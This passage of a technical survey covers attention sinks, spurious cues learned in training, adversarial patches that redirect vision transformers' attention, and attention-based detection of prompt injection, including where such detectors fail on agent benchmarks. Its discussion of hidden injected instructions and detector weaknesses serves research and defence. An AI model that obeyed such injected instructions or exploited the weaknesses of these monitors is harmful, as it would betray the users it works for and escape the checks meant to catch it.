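| Set its value vector to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink vector | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary vector |
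| Use a sink vector from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary vector |
| Use an ordinary token's vector | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

The no-op results show that the sink's vector barely matters as long as it stays close to zero, but the model relies on having somewhere to put the weight. For broadcast sinks, the vector matters too. Since a sink vector from another image works fairly well, the broadcast update seems to be largely the same whatever the image shows. A large weight on such a sink can therefore affect the output without revealing much about the image.

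### The same image pattern with opposite effects

These tests used models that process only images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in models that answer questions about images, which feed image patches into a language model along with the text. The researchers looked for patches that lay outside the object the question was about, but got at least 100 times the attention they would have if the question's attention to the image were spread evenly.

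In four models whose layers all attend to the whole prompt, these patches held 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output, measured by vector length. Their keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's sink. When Zhang and colleagues edited these keys to remove the similarity, the attention mostly returned to the text's sink, and the models gave the same answer as before 94% to 99% of the time.

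Google's Gemma-4 models also have image patches that draw most of the attention the image receives, but these patches have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate their layers' output. Most of Gemma-4's layers attend only to a limited window of tokens, so the question is often too far from the text's sink to attend to it. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fit in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text. The patches had apparently been substituting for the text's sink. The same key edit changed Gemma-4's answers more often, with agreement between 78% and 96%.

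An attention map that highlights a patch of background is therefore a poor guide to where either kind of model found its answer. Ignoring that patch when calculating the layer's output would be nearly harmless in the first four models but a serious error in Gemma-4. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for text. Its results suggest that the sinks most useful for detecting made-up answers are mainly those with larger value vectors.

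### Catch, tag, release

A broadcast sink can also mark a group of tokens for later layers. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) calls this "catch, tag, and release". Several tokens attend to the same sink (catch), the sink's value vector adds the same large component to each of them (tag), and the tokens carry this component through the residual stream to later layers (release).

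They show how this could work in a small model that averages the numbers after a separator. Given 7, a separator, 2 and 4, the model should output 3.

1. Each number $x$ has the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator has $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. The separator's score with any later number is $s$, so 2 and 4 give it nearly all their attention.
2. The value matrix deletes the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second. The separator therefore adds $(0, s)$ to the vectors for 2 and 4. The 7 can't attend to the separator because it comes earlier, so it gets no tag.
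3. In the next layer, the last token's score with another token is roughly proportional to the product of their tags. The 2 and the 4 get equal weights of about 0.5, the 7 and the separator get almost none, and the output is 3.

In the first layer's attention map, the tokens 2 and 4 attend almost entirely to a separator that contains no number. That weight is essential to the answer because the next layer uses it to determine which numbers to include in the average. The researchers say that averaging requires this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that the mechanism is one way to compute an average.

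The evidence from a full-sized model is less direct. In one layer 3 head of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, one prompt produced two attention sinks, and the head's outputs were grouped by which sink each token attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17. This shows that the tags last across layers, but it doesn't show that later layers use them.

They also compared three ways of removing half of the model's parameters. One method, OATS, preserved sinks that the other two destroyed. When the prompt contained no examples, all three compressed models did about equally well on exam questions. With more examples, the OATS version did better than the others, as we would expect if tags help a model keep examples apart. But OATS may also preserve other useful structure, which could explain the difference instead.

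A revised version of the work, *Attention Sinks*, reports that tags can carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true, and describes a small task on which training produces the mechanism. The original version limits the account to sinks later in the text, whose positions depend on the prompt, and accepts that the first token may act as a no-op.

### Do sinks cancel weak signals?

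The first token's value vector may be too long and too consistent in direction for attention to it to have no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that this vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with other tokens' value vectors, which had an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found typical cosines of −0.1 to −0.2 between the first token and the rest in all five of their models. The first token's vector therefore tends to point away from the others.

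A sink whose vector points away from those of the other tokens could help to remove noise. Suppose a head has nothing to add and gives the sink a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.001 for each of 100 other tokens. If those tokens' vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, their weighted sum would have length 0.01. With an average cosine of 0.2 between them, the sum has length 0.046, because the vectors partly reinforce one another. The sink's vector subtracts some of this unwanted signal.

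Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe the head's output with a simple formula:

$$\|y\|^2 \approx a^2 s^2 + 2a(1-a)\,g + (1-a)^2 k^2$$

Here $a$ is the sink's weight, $s$ is the length of its vector, $k$ is the length of the weighted average of the other vectors, and $g$ is the dot product of that average with the sink's vector. If the sink's vector in the example has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of the other tokens' vectors, the output reaches its minimum length of 0.14 when the sink's weight is 0.76. The output's length is 0.20 when the sink receives all the attention.

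They found such a minimum below a weight of 1 in Llama-3.1-8B and attribute it to the opposing directions. But the formula gives a minimum below 1 even if the sink is at right angles to the content, and in the example it would fall at 0.84. The measured cosines are therefore better evidence of opposition than the position of the minimum is.

When researchers gradually shortened the sink's vector toward zero in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that have a sink, perplexity rose steadily, so the model does use the vector. In DINOv2's no-op sinks, by contrast, setting the vector to zero had little effect. The Llama test changed nearly every layer at once, so the rise could be the sum of many small effects.

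The rise in perplexity doesn't show what the vector is for. A model trained with a small constant update might do worse without it even if the update had nothing to do with noise. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found that weak head outputs pointed in the same general direction as the content vectors without the sink's vector, but were roughly perpendicular or slightly opposed to them with it. The first result is almost inevitable, because without the sink the output is a sum of content vectors with positive weights. The sink does oppose weak content signals, but whether that opposition improves Llama's predictions remains untested.

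## Can training data teach a model to attend to the wrong token?

Unlike a typical attention sink, the word "Paris" in the invented film review drives the prediction, because the classifier has learned a spurious correlation. Training adjusts attention scores to reduce error on the training examples, and an accidental cue can do that as well as a genuine one.

### How training changes an attention score

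The loss $L$ measures the model's error during training. Let $g_i = \partial L/\partial o_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output $o_i$. Moving $o_i$ slightly in the direction opposite to $g_i$ lowers the loss.

Raising one token's score raises its weight and lowers all the others. From the softmax formula,

$$\frac{\partial a_{il}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{il}(\delta_{jl} - a_{ij})$$

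where $\delta_{jl}$ is 1 if $j$ and $l$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the value vectors and adding up gives the change in the head's output:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \sum_l a_{il}(\delta_{jl} - a_{ij})\,v_l = a_{ij}(v_j - o_i)$$

The effect on the loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i)$$

Gradient descent raises a token's attention score if shifting the output toward that token's value vector would lower the loss, and reduces the score if the shift would increase the loss. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives an equivalent formula. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) proves that this update matches a rule from reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when its result is better than the current average.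 The update is based only on the training loss, and the formula has no term for whether a token is relevant to the task.

The factor $a_{ij}$ makes scores change faster for tokens that already have more weight. If two tokens have the same value vector, the score of the one with a weight of 0.3 changes 30 times as fast as that of the one with a weight of 0.01. But the other factor, $v_j - o_i$, shrinks as the token's weight approaches 1, because the output then approaches that token's value vector. If $r$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, $v_j - o_i$ equals $(1-a_{ij})(v_j - r)$. The score's rate of change is therefore proportional to $a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a weight of 0.01 or 0.99.

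Training also changes the value vectors. The gradient for $v_j$ is $\sum_i a_{ij}\,g_i$, so a token with more weight gets a larger update, which makes its value vector more useful to the queries that attend to it. That raises the token's attention score further. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop.

### Three tokens over ten updates

Suppose a classifier trains on favorable reviews that all contain "Paris", "superb" and "film". Each token's value is a single number, and a higher output makes "favorable" more likely. The three attention weights start out equal. "Paris" has a value of 1.2 and "superb" has a value of 1.0. "Film" is just as common in unfavorable reviews, so its value stays at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the output gradient is always −1 and the step size is 1.

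The output starts at 0.73. In the first update, the score of "Paris" rises by 1/3 × (1.2 − 0.73), or 0.16. The score of "superb" rises by 0.09, and the score of "film" falls by 0.24. The values of "Paris" and "superb" both rise by 0.33, but from then on "Paris" has more weight and gains faster.

| Updates | Weight of "Paris" | Weight of "superb" | Weight of "film" | Value of "superb" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
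| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 49% | 38% | 13% | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 61% | 32% | 7% | 2.81 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 93% | 5% | 1% | 3.81 | 6.93 |

At first, both words gain weight while "film" loses it. By the fifth update, the value of "superb" is below the output, so its score starts to drop, even though the word is still good evidence that the review is favorable. A lead of 1.2 to 1.0 has turned into weights of 93% and 5%. In a real model, the output gradient would shrink as the predictions improved, which would slow these updates without changing their direction.

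Agarwal and colleagues showed that attention can sharpen even when there is nothing general to learn. They trained a single attention head on five random vectors with random labels. Within about 100 updates, each query's attention had concentrated on a few positions. Softmax can enlarge an incidental difference in scores within a single forward pass, but here training had also increased the score differences themselves.

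### Frequency can beat reliability

In this example, "Paris" needed an early advantage, and Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) explain how a word can get one in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer. Early in training, the model spreads its attention evenly while it learns which words go with which labels. It learns only later to attend to the words that already predict the right label.

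To test this, they trained classifiers with attention weights fixed at equal values and measured how strongly each word alone would predict the correct label. On film reviews, the word that a normally trained model attended to most was among the top 5% by this measure in 53% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance. On short sentences labeled for sentiment, the figure was 20%, compared with 8% by chance.

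They also used a simplified model to derive how fast a word becomes associated with a label at the very start of training. With two labels and texts of equal length, the speed is proportional to the number of times the word appears with one label minus the number of times it appears with the other. Suppose "Paris" appears in 200 favorable reviews and 20 unfavorable ones, while "superb" appears in 50 favorable reviews and no unfavorable ones. "Superb" is the more reliable sign of a favorable review, but the model initially learns to associate "Paris" with the favorable label 3.6 times as fast because "Paris" is more common.

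Attention doesn't always go to the words that best predict the label on their own. Snell and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. Two tokens each strongly favor a different wrong answer and count strongly against the one the other favors. Alone, either token gives the right answer a probability of less than 1%. With half the weight on each, their errors cancel and the probability rises to 86%. A third token gives the right answer a probability of 33% on its own, but the best weight for it is zero. Snell and colleagues say such cases are rare in real data.

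### When the growth stops or reverses

A token's weight stops growing when it has nearly all the attention, when the loss is so small that the output gradient vanishes, or when the tokens that still have weight are all equally helpful. Agarwal and colleagues report that in small models, attention patterns settled early while the value vectors kept changing and the predictions kept improving, so a preference formed early in training can last.

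Counterexamples can reverse the growth. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that any review mentioning Paris is favorable. With the usual classification loss, an unfavorable Paris review then pushes the score of "Paris" down 19 times as hard as a similar favorable review pushes it up. If one Paris review in 20 is unfavorable, the two effects balance at that level of confidence. If none is unfavorable, nothing in the data pushes the score back down. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that attention dropout, which randomly removes attention weights during training, can weaken the feedback loop.

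### Which token wins in the long run

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied where this process ends. Their model has one attention layer, and a single trainable query $p$ gathers information for a yes-or-no classification. They measure a token's usefulness by how far its value pushes the output toward the training label, and call the most useful token in each example optimal. If the value vectors stay fixed, they prove that under certain conditions $p$ grows without limit while its direction approaches the solution of

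$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot (k_{\text{selected}} - k_t) \ge 1$$

for every other token $t$ in every training example. This is the problem that a support vector machine, a classic method for separating two groups of points, solves when it looks for the widest possible gap. Here the gap separates the keys of the selected tokens from all the other keys. As $p$ grows, the differences between scores grow with it, and the weight on each selected token approaches 1.

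Even a slight difference in usefulness can therefore produce a weight close to 1. Which token is "optimal" depends only on the training labels and the value vectors. If "Paris" pushes the output toward the label slightly more than "superb" does, "Paris" is the optimal token.

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent can settle on a token that is only locally optimal, meaning more useful than the tokens whose keys lie closest to the line dividing it from the others. Which token it selects then depends on where training starts. Their guarantee that training finds the globally optimal direction from any starting point covers only a single training example in which all the other tokens are equally useful. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to separate query and key matrices, again for one layer.

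Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on small photographs for 400 epochs. As the theory predicts, the classification token's attention was scattered at first and narrowed to a few patches as the query and key matrices grew. They say these patches have features that help classification, but the narrowing doesn't establish this, since the theory predicts the same pattern for an accidental cue.

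### How a model can fit wrong labels and still do well

Labels can also be wrong. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analyze what happens to attention when a small share of the training labels have been flipped at random. Each example in their data model contains four kinds of tokens, all with random noise added:

- One relevant token carries a strong signal for the true class.
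- One confusing token carries a weak signal for the opposite class.
- Some tokens carry a weak signal for the true class.
- The remaining tokens contain only noise.

In one setup, the value part of the model stays fixed and training changes only the part that determines the attention weights. The model should attend to the relevant token to fit a correctly labeled example, but it has to attend to something else, such as the confusing token, to fit a mislabeled one.

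The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the strong signal, $\sigma$ is the noise level in each coordinate and $d$ is the number of coordinates. If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much larger than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, the model ignores the wrong labels and attends to the relevant token everywhere. If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much smaller than $1/n$, but not too small, the model fits every label, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new examples correctly. This is benign overfitting. The number of examples matters because they all share the class signals, while the noise is different in each one. More examples therefore strengthen what the model learns about the signal, but don't help it memorize any particular example.

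In the benign case, the relevant token in a mislabeled example first loses attention weight, because it supports the true class and so contradicts the label. Then the confusing token gains weight until the model outputs the wrong label it was given. The model can treat this example differently because it has memorized the noise in its tokens. A new example has different noise, so the shared class signal directs attention to the relevant token.

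Good performance on new data comes much later than a good fit to the training data. In Sakamoto and Sato's analysis, the required training time grows exponentially with $1/(n \cdot \text{SNR}^2)$. Once a correctly labeled example gives its relevant token a weight close to 1, the factor $a(1-a)$ makes the updates from that example tiny, so a few mislabeled examples can temporarily dominate training.

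They tested this with 20 training examples of eight tokens each, 20% label noise and $\sigma = 1$.

| Signal length | Coordinates | $\text{SNR}^2$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 100% | 87% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 100% |

With the weakest signal, the model sometimes fit a wrong label by attending to a token of pure noise, and it was less accurate on new data. With the strongest signal, it fit only the correct labels. The middle row is the benign case, although its $\text{SNR}^2$ of 0.2 is four times $1/n$ rather than far below it. The theorem gives the order of the outcomes but not the exact boundaries between them.

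Sakamoto and Sato then retrained the last attention layer of pretrained image and text models with 10% of the labels wrong. Training loss was close to zero on both handwritten digits and news topics. On the digits, test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 examples to 91.4% with 1,000, which resembles benign overfitting. On the news topics, test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6%. These figures broadly fit the theory, but they don't show which tokens the models attended to.

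An attention map for a training example can therefore highlight a misleading token even if the model attends to the right tokens in new data. An accidental cue like "Paris" is a more serious problem than random label errors. Those errors have no common pattern, so the model has to memorize them one by one. A cue that appears in many examples works like a class signal, and more data of the same kind strengthens it.

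### Watermarks and missing balls

Image models offer clear examples of such cues. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) studied three vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labeled images. The other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from unlabeled images, and MAE did so by reconstructing missing parts. Each model divides an image into 196 patches. The researchers removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell.

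The researchers removed patches entirely instead of painting over them because a gray or black square is itself a visible feature that can change the prediction, a problem called missingness bias. When they masked parts of several photographs, a conventional image network mistook a panda for a soccer ball and a corgi for a doormat. Vision transformers that didn't receive the masked patches still classified these images correctly. A transformer can do this because it accepts any number of tokens, whereas a conventional network needs a complete grid of pixels.

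Kang and colleagues then divided the largest effect of any patch outside the labeled object's bounding box by the largest effect of any patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch was outside the box. In some photographs, the most influential patches covered a watermark. The ratio was also high for small objects, averaging 3.8 for hockey pucks and 3.4 for ping-pong balls in the model trained with labels, even in images that all three models classified correctly. In sports photographs, the models often relied on the people instead of the ball.

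In breast scans, models trained to classify masses sometimes relied on chest fat outside the breast.

A high ratio doesn't always indicate a spurious correlation. Space bars had the highest average ratio in the model trained with labels, at 5.0, but the surrounding keys are reasonable evidence for a space bar. Some boxes also cover only part of the object. As a check, Kang and colleagues added noise inside or outside the relevant area and compared the effects. The two methods agreed on whether the ratio was above 1 for 63% to 77% of images, depending on the model.

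As with redundant words in a text, removing one patch at a time can miss a cue that several patches share. In the model trained with labels, removing the most influential patch lowered confidence by only 6 percentage points on average, while removing the 20 most influential patches lowered it by 20 points.

### Would an attention map reveal the cue?

Kang and colleagues calculated the same ratio from attention weights and compared it with the ratio from patch removal.

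| | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio from patch removal | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with the ratio from attention | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

These figures are for images that all three models classified correctly. When the researchers compared the average effects, rather than the largest ones, inside and outside the box, the correlation rose to 0.81 for DINO but stayed at 0.23 for the model trained with labels and 0.33 for MAE. DINO's attention maps were therefore a fairly good guide to whether it relied on the background, while the other two models' maps were not. Kang and colleagues advise against using attention maps as a substitute for removing patches.

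If a map highlights a watermark and removing the watermark changes the prediction, the map correctly shows what the model used. Blocking attention to the watermark in that one image wouldn't change what the model learned. The gradient formula suggests changing the training data instead. If watermarks were equally common in every class, or "Paris" were equally common in favorable and unfavorable reviews, the training updates to the cue's value would largely cancel out, and the cue would lose the early advantage that drew attention to it.

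## Can a small change to the input redirect attention?

Watermarks and words like "Paris" mislead a model because of what it learned in training. An attacker can also redirect a trained model's attention by changing a small part of its input. In some image models, altering 0.5% of the picture reduces accuracy to almost zero.

### One key that matches every query

A token's attention score depends on the dot product of its key with the query. If all the queries have a large component in the same direction, moving one key in that direction raises its score for every query at once. Softmax then takes weight from all the other tokens. When a token's score rises by $\Delta$ and the other scores stay the same, its weight changes from $a$ to

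$$\frac{a\,e^{\Delta}}{1-a+a\,e^{\Delta}}$$

If 197 tokens share a query's attention equally, raising one token's score by 9.9 takes its weight from 0.5% to 99%.

A small example has three queries, (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1), and four tokens with the keys (0, 2), (0, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 0). Each score is the dot product of a query and a key. The table shows the fourth token's weight before and after its key moves by 3 units.

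| Query | Key at (0, 0) | Key moved to (3, 0) | Key moved to (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10% | 98% | 70% |
| (2, 0) | 25% | 99% | 25% |
| (2, −1) | 10% | 98% | 1% |

All three queries have the same first coordinate, so moving the fourth token's key along that coordinate adds 6 to its score with every query. Moving it along the second coordinate raises its score with one query and lowers it with another. With the key at (3, 0), the first token's share of the attention from query (2, 1) falls from 78% to 2%, although the first token has not changed.

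The first token in Llama becomes an attention sink through the same geometry, but it adds little to the output because its value vector is short. An attacker who alters a token changes both its key and its value vector, and can make many positions receive the same misleading update.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, studied when this kind of steering is easy. In their simplified setup, every coordinate of a token's vector varies randomly around a mean $\mu$. The query matrix multiplies vectors by $-w$ and the key matrix multiplies them by $w$, so queries and keys form two separate clusters. The attacker can change each coordinate of one token by at most $\epsilon$. Shifting every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the right direction raises the token's score by about $w^2 \epsilon \mu \sqrt{d_k}$ for a typical query. With $w = \mu = 1$ and $\epsilon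 = 0.5$, the increase is 4 for vectors with 64 coordinates and 8 for vectors with 256. If $\mu$ is zero, the queries have no shared direction, so the same shift raises some scores and lowers others.

Trained image models seem to meet these conditions. Their inputs to attention usually aren't centered on zero, and training enlarges the query and key matrices. In the first layer of one model, the combined query-key matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training and 61 after. In the sixth layer, the maximum after training was only 4.8, so some layers are probably much easier to steer than others.

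### A patch the size of one token

Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on ViT, a standard vision transformer, and DeiT, a later variant. They placed a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 photographs, where it covered exactly one token. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image and 0.17% of a 384 × 384 image. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model.

The researchers compared patches designed only to cause wrong classifications with patches also designed to raise the altered token's attention scores. Ordinary attacks follow the gradient of the classification loss, which is a poor guide for changing the attention weights. Softmax barely responds to small changes in score when one weight is close to 1, and the gradient through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the value vectors. They therefore targeted the scores before softmax.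 The table shows accuracy under the version of the attack that targeted the classification token's attention.

| Model | No patch | Ordinary patch | Patch targeting attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 × 384 images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 × 384 images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

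The ordinary patch caused most of the drop in accuracy. Targeting attention lowered accuracy by a further 11 percentage points in one model and by about 1 point in another. These differences may understate the role of attention, because an ordinary patch can redirect attention too.

Their experiment on DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs, isolates attention better. They designed some patches solely to redirect attention in the first transformer layer, without using the model's answers. One such patch, covering less than 0.64% of the image, cut one version's detection score from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100, while an ordinary patch cut it only to 31.8. The researchers ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the model was missing objects elsewhere. The effect was weaker in a smaller version of DETR, where the attention-only patch lowered the score from 53.0 to 29.5, and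 a smaller attention-only patch did no better than an ordinary one.

Later research confirms that patches can fool vision transformers, but not always by targeting attention. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) adapted techniques developed for convolutional networks, an older design that doesn't depend on attention. Their patches fooled four transformers trained to recognize people, with success rates from 40% to nearly 100%.

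A defense can also work without using attention weights. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's vector with the average for clean images at the same position. Before the first attention layer, it scrambles the two to eight tokens that differ most. The authors report accuracy within 2–3% of the level on clean images, and found that scrambling half of the patch was usually enough. They tested four published attacks, but not the one by Lovisotto's team.

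Differential attention subtracts one softmax attention map from another to cancel noise. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) argues that this subtraction makes shallow models more sensitive to small input changes than standard attention does, but can make deep models less sensitive.

### Inserted instructions in text

Text models show a similar shift during prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the material a model is processing. For example, an email that a model is asked to correct for grammar might contain an instruction to do something else. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the user's original instruction. In some heads of Llama-3-8B, this attention fell sharply when the prompt contained an attack, and moved to the inserted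 instruction. The kinds of attack that succeeded more often left less attention on the original instruction.

This is a correlation. A model has to read an inserted instruction to carry it out, so we would expect attention to move even if other parts of the model determined which instruction it followed. Hung and colleagues didn't test whether restoring the original attention during an attack would return the model to its task.

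### Attention and predictions can change separately

Attention and the model's output both changed in the DETR and prompt injection experiments. The DETR result is stronger evidence that redirecting attention can cause a wrong answer, because the patch targeted only attention.

Attention can also change while the prediction stays the same. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced words with synonyms and kept only changes that left the predicted class the same. The substitutions altered attention maps in BERT and two related transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet, although self-attention seemed to change less easily than the other explanations they tested. Across BERT's 144 heads, with up to 20% of the words replaced, the weights in later layers changed most. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022)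 also describes substitutions that changed explanations without lowering the model's confidence in the correct class.

Ivankay and colleagues conclude that such explanations are unfaithful, since similar inputs with the same prediction should have similar explanations. But a faithful explanation may have to change if the model starts relying on different words. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", for example, replacing "dull" with a weaker synonym could make the model rely more on "tedious" while still predicting a negative review. To check whether this had happened, researchers would need to remove each word from both versions and compare the effects. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran a different test, in which they replaced the attention weights inside a model and left the input alone.

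The prediction could also change while the attention map looks normal. In the earlier "not good" example, replacing "not" with "very" leaves the previous-token head's map unchanged but can reverse the prediction, because the two words have different value vectors.

The experimental evidence for this in transformers is indirect. Lovisotto's gradient measurements suggest that ordinary attacks work mainly through the value vectors, but they don't prove that the attention maps stayed normal. Lovisotto's paper also describes concurrent research in which an ordinary patch attack did draw attention to the patch.

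More direct evidence comes from a recurrent network with one attention layer. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) added slight noise to the vector of one input word. On a dataset of emotions, the attention weights changed by only 0.002 on a measure that can't exceed 1. The output changed by 20.1, compared with 1.8 to 3.7 for versions of the network trained to resist disturbances. These output figures exceed the usual maximum of 1 for their measure, so they can only be compared with one another. They also don't measure how often the predicted class changed. None of these studies demonstrates a transformer whose prediction flips while all its attention maps stay the same.

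### Training attention to withstand disturbance

Adversarial training exposes a model to harmful changes during training so that it learns to resist them. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, applied this to the attention scores instead of the input. At each step, their method estimates the small change in the scores $s$ that would increase the loss $L$ most:

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_s L$$

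It then trains the model to perform well with both the original scores $s$ and the disturbed scores $s + r$. A second version, Attention iAT, builds the disturbance from the differences between words' scores, which tends to make the contrast between words clearer.

They tested both versions on ten datasets, using recurrent networks with one attention layer. They also measured how well the attention weights correlated with word importance estimated from gradients. These are the results for short film reviews:

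| Training method | F1 score | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 0.65 |
| Random noise in the scores | 81.9% | 0.53 |
| Worst-case disturbance | 81.7% | 0.85 |
| Attention iAT | 82.2% | 0.88 |

Random noise improved the predictions about as much as the worst-case disturbance did, so most of the gain in accuracy didn't depend on finding the most harmful change. On a question-answering task, Attention iAT raised accuracy from 45.1% to 85.4%, and random noise alone raised it to 80.6%. But Attention iAT raised the correlation with gradients on all ten datasets, while noise lowered it on eight.

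Agreement with gradients doesn't prove faithfulness, because gradients measure only the effect of very small changes. The tests also disturbed the scores inside the model, so they don't show whether attention stays stable when the text changes. In a follow-up, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) extended the method to unlabeled data.

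Hu and colleagues retested the original method with changes to the input, including on BERT with an added attention layer. The outputs became much steadier, but the weights often didn't. When they added slight noise to a word's vector in Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the average shift in attention weights rose from 0.010 with ordinary training to 0.108 with Attention iAT. When they replaced a word with a synonym, the shift fell from 0.585 to 0.136. So whether this training stabilizes attention depends on how the input changes.

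Their method, SEAT, searches for new attention weights that meet three conditions: the predictions stay close to the original ones, the highest-ranked words stay largely the same, and small changes to the weights don't alter the output much. On the same reviews, a synonym replacement shifted the weights by about 0.00001. The F1 score was 0.847, compared with 0.845 for ordinary attention.

Stability alone would be a poor goal, since a map that gave every word the same weight regardless of the text would be perfectly stable. But SEAT also did better than ordinary attention on removal tests with BERT. Its weights scored higher on comprehensiveness on all four datasets tested, meaning that removing the words it ranked highest had a larger effect.

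### Is concentrated attention a warning sign?

Concentrated attention alone is a poor warning sign because ordinary inputs produce it too. Most heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token a large weight, and image models often concentrate attention on patches of plain background. A detector has to compare a model's attention with what is normal for that model and that kind of input, because flagging every large weight would produce constant false alarms.

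Hung and colleagues built a detector that flags an input when too little attention goes to the user's instruction. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of short texts, across five models. Only a few heads carried a clear signal. In Llama-3-8B, the score was 0.99 using 0.3% of the heads and 0.82 using all of them.

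The detector did much worse on AI agents that read long outputs from other software. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) confirmed its average score of 0.97 on short texts but found a score of 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. In one model, 41.7% of heads gave the original instruction a larger share of attention during attacks on these tasks, the opposite of the shift the detector relies on.

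They then trained a classifier that could use heads that shifted in either direction. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on other examples from that benchmark, but no more than 0.65 when trained on different data. These figures are uncertain because there were only 51 AgentDojo examples, but they suggest that attention patterns that are suspicious in one setting may not be suspicious in another.

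In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that altered images drew attention to different regions than normal images did. Their detector scored above 0.95 against each of six attacks. Concentrated attention may also indicate that an image is vulnerable before anyone attacks it. *PatchGuard* (2025) grouped brain scans by how widely a vision transformer spread its attention. An attack reduced the model's performance less on scans where attention was spread over more tokens.

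Even a good detector would produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless inputs. Only about 2% of flagged inputs would be attacks. An alarm would therefore be a reason to inspect the input. The detector might also miss an attack that worked mainly through the value vectors.

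## What happens to predictions when the weights are changed?

Changing a model's input can change both its attention weights and its prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other. Researchers can test this by keeping the input the same and changing the attention weights directly. If the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction.

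The best-known experiments of this kind used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward. These networks usually had one attention layer, near the output. Experiments on transformers have mostly removed whole heads or adjusted many heads at once.

### Giving a trained model different weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace tested models that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$, called a hidden state, at each word. For a yes-or-no classification, the model's output is

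$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t\Big)$$

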